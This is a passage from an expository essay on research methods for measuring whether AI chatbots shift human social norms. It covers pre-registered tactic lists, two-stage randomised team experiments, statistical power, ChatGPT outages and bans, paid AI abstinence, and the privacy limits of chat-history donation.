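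The statistical test treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, even though each essay belonged to dozens of pairs, so the result is less certain than it appears. More importantly, the AI supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays and about two fifths in the Americans', so the essays could have converged even if nobody's own style had changed. Participants never wrote anything afterwards without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the AI's influence carried over to their unaided writing.

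*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students wrote essays with access to a model and later without it. Software detected AI text in their essays while they had access, but the traces disappeared once they wrote unaided. This suggests that students mostly stop writing in an AI's style when they stop using it, although software that looks for AI-written passages could easily miss a student using one or two words more often than before. The essays hadn't become more alike even while students were using the model, so the experiment can't show whether convergence would have lasted.

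### From words to norms

The podcasts and the guessing game make it likely that people can pick up a habit from a chatbot and use it with one another without intending to or noticing. But a speaker gives up almost nothing by using a new word, so its spread is weak evidence about norms of honesty or fairness.

More frequent use of "meticulous" also doesn't show what people expect of each other, since no one thinks less of a colleague for saying "careful" instead.

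The decline of "delve" may have more to do with norms. Speakers may avoid the word because they expect listeners to think a chatbot wrote their lines and to disapprove, in which case they are responding to a normative expectation. Or they may be tired of it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask people how they think listeners judge the word, then see whether those who expect disapproval avoid it more in front of an audience than in private.

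## How drift in social norms could be measured

To find out whether AI has changed a norm, researchers would need several measures of the same people.

Imagine that a workplace chatbot nearly always adds an alternative when it drafts a refusal, such as "I can't finish this by Friday, but I could do it by Tuesday." Few employees do this unprompted. Offering an alternative takes some effort, and it could become a norm if people came to think a bare "no" was rude. A study of whether this had happened would have to answer four questions:

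| Question | Measure | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Did behaviour change? | How people refuse requests before they get the chatbot, and again weeks later without it | Mistaking the chatbot's words for the person's own habit |
| Did the change come from AI? | Whether people pick up the tactics that their own chatbot favours, from a list published in advance | Crediting AI with a fashion that was growing anyway |
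| Did it reach people who were not exposed? | How people without the chatbot behave when some of their colleagues have it, and when none do | Mistaking many separate lessons from one chatbot for spread between people |
| Did expectations change? | What people think their colleagues do and approve of, before and after | Mistaking a common habit for a norm |

To measure behaviour, researchers could have an actor phone employees with an awkward request and record the calls. People who don't know which employees used the chatbot would then judge the recordings. Researchers could also compare the whole mix of replies over time using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Beheim applied to Go openings.

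Researchers would have to repeat their tests after a delay, and probably measure more than one outcome. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 students did creative tasks for seven days, with or without ChatGPT, and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The ChatGPT users' creative gains disappeared, but their ideas stayed more alike, which a test of creativity alone would have missed.

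### Naming the tactics in advance

After a change in behaviour, it is easy to find something that chatbots do and people now do too. Researchers can avoid fooling themselves by predicting which tactics will spread:

1. They give several AI systems, and people who don't use AI, the same few hundred ordinary situations.
2. They select tactics that one system uses often and people rarely use.
3. They publish the list, with a prediction for each tactic, before they observe any users.
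4. They add some decoys, which are equally rare tactics that no system favours.

If the decoys spread as fast as the rest, AI is probably not the cause. In records of speech or writing, synthetic control is a similar way to test whether AI caused a change.

The list of tactics should be short, or the test for each one should be stricter than usual. If researchers test 20 tactics at the usual 5% threshold and AI has affected none of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear to have changed.

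The test is much more convincing if it compares users of systems that behave differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. In the last round of ten-round cooperation games, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated more than half the time in round nine. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, so cooperating to the end would be a good choice for the list, unlike defecting at the end, which most people already do. Researchers could predict that people who had practised with the Claude model would later cooperate with a human partner in the final round more often than people who had practised with the Gemini model. If both groups changed equally, practice itself would be a likelier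 cause than either model's example.

Researchers could also measure forgiveness. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's model cooperated 63% of the time just after its partner had taken advantage of it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Google's. Developers replace models quickly, so researchers would have to measure these rates again in whichever models their participants were using.

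They would also have to assign the systems at random, since forgiving people may prefer a forgiving chatbot.

### Randomising groups, then people

An ordinary experiment gives some people a chatbot and compares them with people who don't have one. If the two groups work together, those with the chatbot may teach the others, and the difference between them will shrink. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because vaccinating some people also protects those around them. They therefore compare unvaccinated people in a partly vaccinated population with people in an unvaccinated one (Halloran, 2024, *Designs for Vaccine Studies*).

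Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 how to measure such effects with a two-stage randomised design. Researchers first randomly assign each group a share of members to expose, then randomly choose which members those will be. In an invented example, they study teams of 20 people who don't yet use AI. They leave half of the teams alone, and in the rest they give the chatbot to ten members. Some weeks later, they take it away and count how many people offer an alternative when they refuse a request:

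| Who | Share using the tactic |
|---|---|
| Everyone in untouched teams | 10% |
| Unexposed people in half-exposed teams | 16% |
| Exposed people in half-exposed teams | 30% |

The total effect on exposed people is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the spread to their colleagues is 16 − 10 = 6 points. On average, the tactic becomes 13 points more common in the half-exposed teams. Someone who studied only those teams would find a difference of 30 − 16 = 14 points, which would understate the effect on exposed people and miss the spread. As *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out, the difference within groups is always the total effect minus the spread, here 20 − 6.

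Comparing treated people with their untreated neighbours can also overstate a benefit. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of job training in a place with a fixed number of jobs. Trained people find work more often than their untrained neighbours, but only by taking jobs from them, so the training has no overall benefit. Similarly, if a chatbot taught half of a sales team to win clients from the other half, a comparison within the team would make the tactic look valuable to the firm.

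The six points don't prove that people taught one another, because unexposed employees might have used a colleague's chatbot or copied the wording of emails it wrote. To rule this out, researchers could remove the chatbot and then bring newcomers into the teams, as in a transmission chain. The 20 points also include whatever exposed people learned from each other. Researchers could estimate the chatbot's own effect by studying teams with only one exposed member.

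Varying the share further would show whether the spread accelerates as more colleagues use the chatbot. Baird and colleagues give a formula for the two shares that measure this most precisely. For teams of 20 with the modest similarity between teammates assumed below, researchers should expose about three people in half of the teams and 17 in the rest. Detecting a tipping point would take at least three shares, because any two points fit a straight line. Each extra share leaves fewer teams for estimating the average effect.

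Researchers have already used this design to study behaviour that depends on norms. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned villages different "dosages" of a health programme, then chose households at random within each village. The researchers assumed that people might influence others in their own village but not in other villages. In a study of exposure to AI, that assumption would be more plausible for separate offices than for people who share an online forum.

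On a forum, researchers can instead track how influence spreads from each person to others. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to randomly chosen Reddit users, either from an account that looked human or from an obvious bot. They then counted the recipients' later posts and other users' responses to them, and found that the awards increased neither. This is a good way to measure whether activity spreads, but it would not detect people picking up a tactic from each other. To detect that, the researchers would have had to check whether users who replied to the recipients began praising others in the same way.

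Giving people a chatbot also doesn't mean they will use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, therefore estimates the effects of access and use separately. Researchers usually estimate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the share of people with access who use the tool. If access raises a tactic's use by 12 points and 60% of people with access use the chatbot, the estimated effect on users is 20 points. This assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use the chatbot, which is false if they learn from colleagues who do. The effect of access is therefore the safer figure in a study of how tactics spread.

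### How many people it would take

Teammates tend to behave alike because they share a manager, a workload and a sense of what is polite. A second person from the same team therefore tells researchers less than a person from a new one. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of people per group and ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers. If it is 1, they all behave identically and there is no point in observing more than one.

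With teams of 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. If each team is wholly exposed or wholly unexposed, 800 people therefore provide about as much information as 800 / 1.95 ≈ 410 independently sampled people.

The spread to colleagues is harder to detect than the effect on the people with the chatbot. If the invented study had 40 teams, half of them untouched, the standard error of the six-point spread would be about 3.8 points. Researchers using the usual significance threshold would almost certainly detect the 20-point total effect, but they would miss a real six-point spread nearly two times in three. They would need about 2,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the spread. A study large enough to show clearly that AI changes its users may therefore be much too small to show whether the change reaches anyone else.

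Adding teams would improve precision more than enlarging them. Doubling the number of teams would cut the standard error to 2.7 points, while doubling team size would cut it only to 3.1.

### When almost everyone already uses AI

These designs need people who haven't been exposed to AI agents, and there are fewer such people every month. Researchers have several partial remedies and have already used most of them, but to study work, markets or well-being rather than norms.

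One way to measure drift in social norms is to study a workplace that introduces AI in stages. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) analysed data on 5,172 customer support workers at a firm that gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. Less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones, and workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

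When technical problems took the assistant offline, workers were still more productive than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. This is evidence of carryover in a real job. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant was passing on the habits of the firm's best workers, so the tactics it suggested probably came from people. If workers still waiting for the assistant learned from colleagues who had it, comparing the two groups would also understate its effect. A firm could avoid this by introducing AI to whole teams in a random order.

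Outages of public chatbots affect far more people. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether small investors trade alike. It compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Singapore Management University reports that Professor Lin's team found trading volume about 10% below average during ChatGPT outages. These studies show what people do differently while they have AI. An outage could also show whether people keep using a tactic for an afternoon without AI, but hardly anyone's view of what is polite will change in that time.

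Italy banned ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator acted over privacy, not ChatGPT's economic effects, which makes the ban a useful natural experiment. Two studies used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, and their findings partly disagreed. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, with novices the most affected. They note that Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at only a few days on either side of the ban.

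Bonabi and colleagues also measured how people dealt with each other. When access returned, programmers reviewed each other's code, reported problems and joined discussions 9.6% more. The study counted these activities, not how people behaved in them, so we don't know whether programmers became more or less courteous. Some Italians could have evaded the ban or switched to another chatbot, which would make its effects look smaller, though the researchers' checks suggest this mattered little.

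Researchers can also pay people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. In a survey afterwards, about 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

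The experiment also shows that abstinence is hard to enforce. Among those who completed the final survey, 19% of the two-week group had broken the rules, compared with 8% of the one-day group. Only people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI could take part, so the study leaves out those who value it most.

A more serious limitation of outages, bans and paid breaks is that they reveal only the effects that depend on having AI. They miss lasting habits, which are the ones most likely to spread. For example, an employee who has learned from a chatbot to offer alternatives may keep doing so throughout a two-week break. Researchers who compared her with people still using the chatbot would find no difference, even if everyone in both groups had learned the tactic from it.

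Model updates avoid this problem because they change which tactics people encounter without taking the AI away. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, while it rose from 8% to 57% across Google's. If users of each company's models began to drift in opposite directions soon after such updates, a general change in manners would not easily explain the difference. Researchers have used model releases to help interpret the decline in the use of "delve", but words are easier to trace than cooperation. A model may not behave in ordinary conversation as it does in a bare game. A company may also offer several models at once, and a larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, cooperated 48% of the time. Researchers would therefore have to test the versions people used before and after the update.

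Archives from before ChatGPT's release provide a baseline that no current experiment can. They work well for Go moves and podcast vocabulary, but they rarely include what people expected of each other, and researchers can no longer survey people as they were in 2021, before exposure. The best substitute may be to repeat old experiments on fairness and cooperation in which participants rated how appropriate different choices were, using the same wording and similar participants. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes since then, so a shift in the ratings would be a reason to investigate further rather than evidence of AI's influence.

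### Asking about expectations, again and again

Researchers should start asking about expectations before the change they want to study. Mutzner and colleagues asked only after their participants had played with a bot. In the office example, a survey every six months could ask:

- When you have to refuse a colleague's request, how often do you offer an alternative?
- Out of ten colleagues, how many do you think usually offer one?
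- Out of ten colleagues, how many do you think would disapprove of a refusal without one?

The last two are guesses about other people, so researchers can compare them with those people's own answers. Researchers can also pay participants for accurate guesses, much as they pay people for matching each other's ratings in the Krupka–Weber method. If the answers hardly change, an equivalence test can show whether any shift is too small to matter.

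Bicchieri's definition also requires that people follow the rule because of these expectations. To test this, researchers could randomly assign each participant one of two descriptions of an office and ask what they would do there. In one, most people offer alternatives and disapprove of those who don't. In the other, hardly anyone does either. People with a private habit should give the same answer whichever description they read, while people following a norm should be more likely to offer alternatives in the first office.

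Answering the same questions every six months may itself make people think about how they refuse requests. A randomly chosen part of the sample should therefore answer only the final survey, to show whether the earlier surveys had an effect.

To link changing expectations to AI, researchers also need to know who used which system, and people's own accounts may be unreliable. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues ended, the group that had stopped using AI for longer reported using it much less than the other group, but ChatGPT's records showed no clear difference. The records covered fewer people and only one chatbot, so both results could be right, but self-reports alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

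Companies that run chatbots can link surveys to usage more easily than anyone else. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT linked 4,076 survey responses to users' accounts. Software classified the users' conversations, for example by whether someone seemed lonely, without anyone reading them. A similar system could count how often a chatbot offered alternatives in its drafts. But outside researchers can't do this without the company's help. People also chose whether to answer the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

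Independent researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained theirs under European data protection law and donated them. The files included profile details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Donors also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 237 people donated their chats. People who had used chatbots for longer, who disclosed more about themselves or who were single were more likely to donate, while those who used them most intensely were less likely. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the correction is only as good as its assumptions about why people donate.

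Protecting data donors' privacy conflicts with following them over time. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donated ChatGPT histories and their donors. This made the donors harder to identify, but it also prevented them from having their histories deleted later. Repeated surveys need such a link, because researchers must match each person's answers to their chats for years. Someone who stole the data could then learn what a named employee had told a chatbot about her marriage and her colleagues.

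A participant's colleagues may also appear in her chats, though they never agreed to take part. It would be safer to have a program on each participant's computer count the tactics on the published list and send researchers only the totals. The researchers would then miss any tactic missing from the list.
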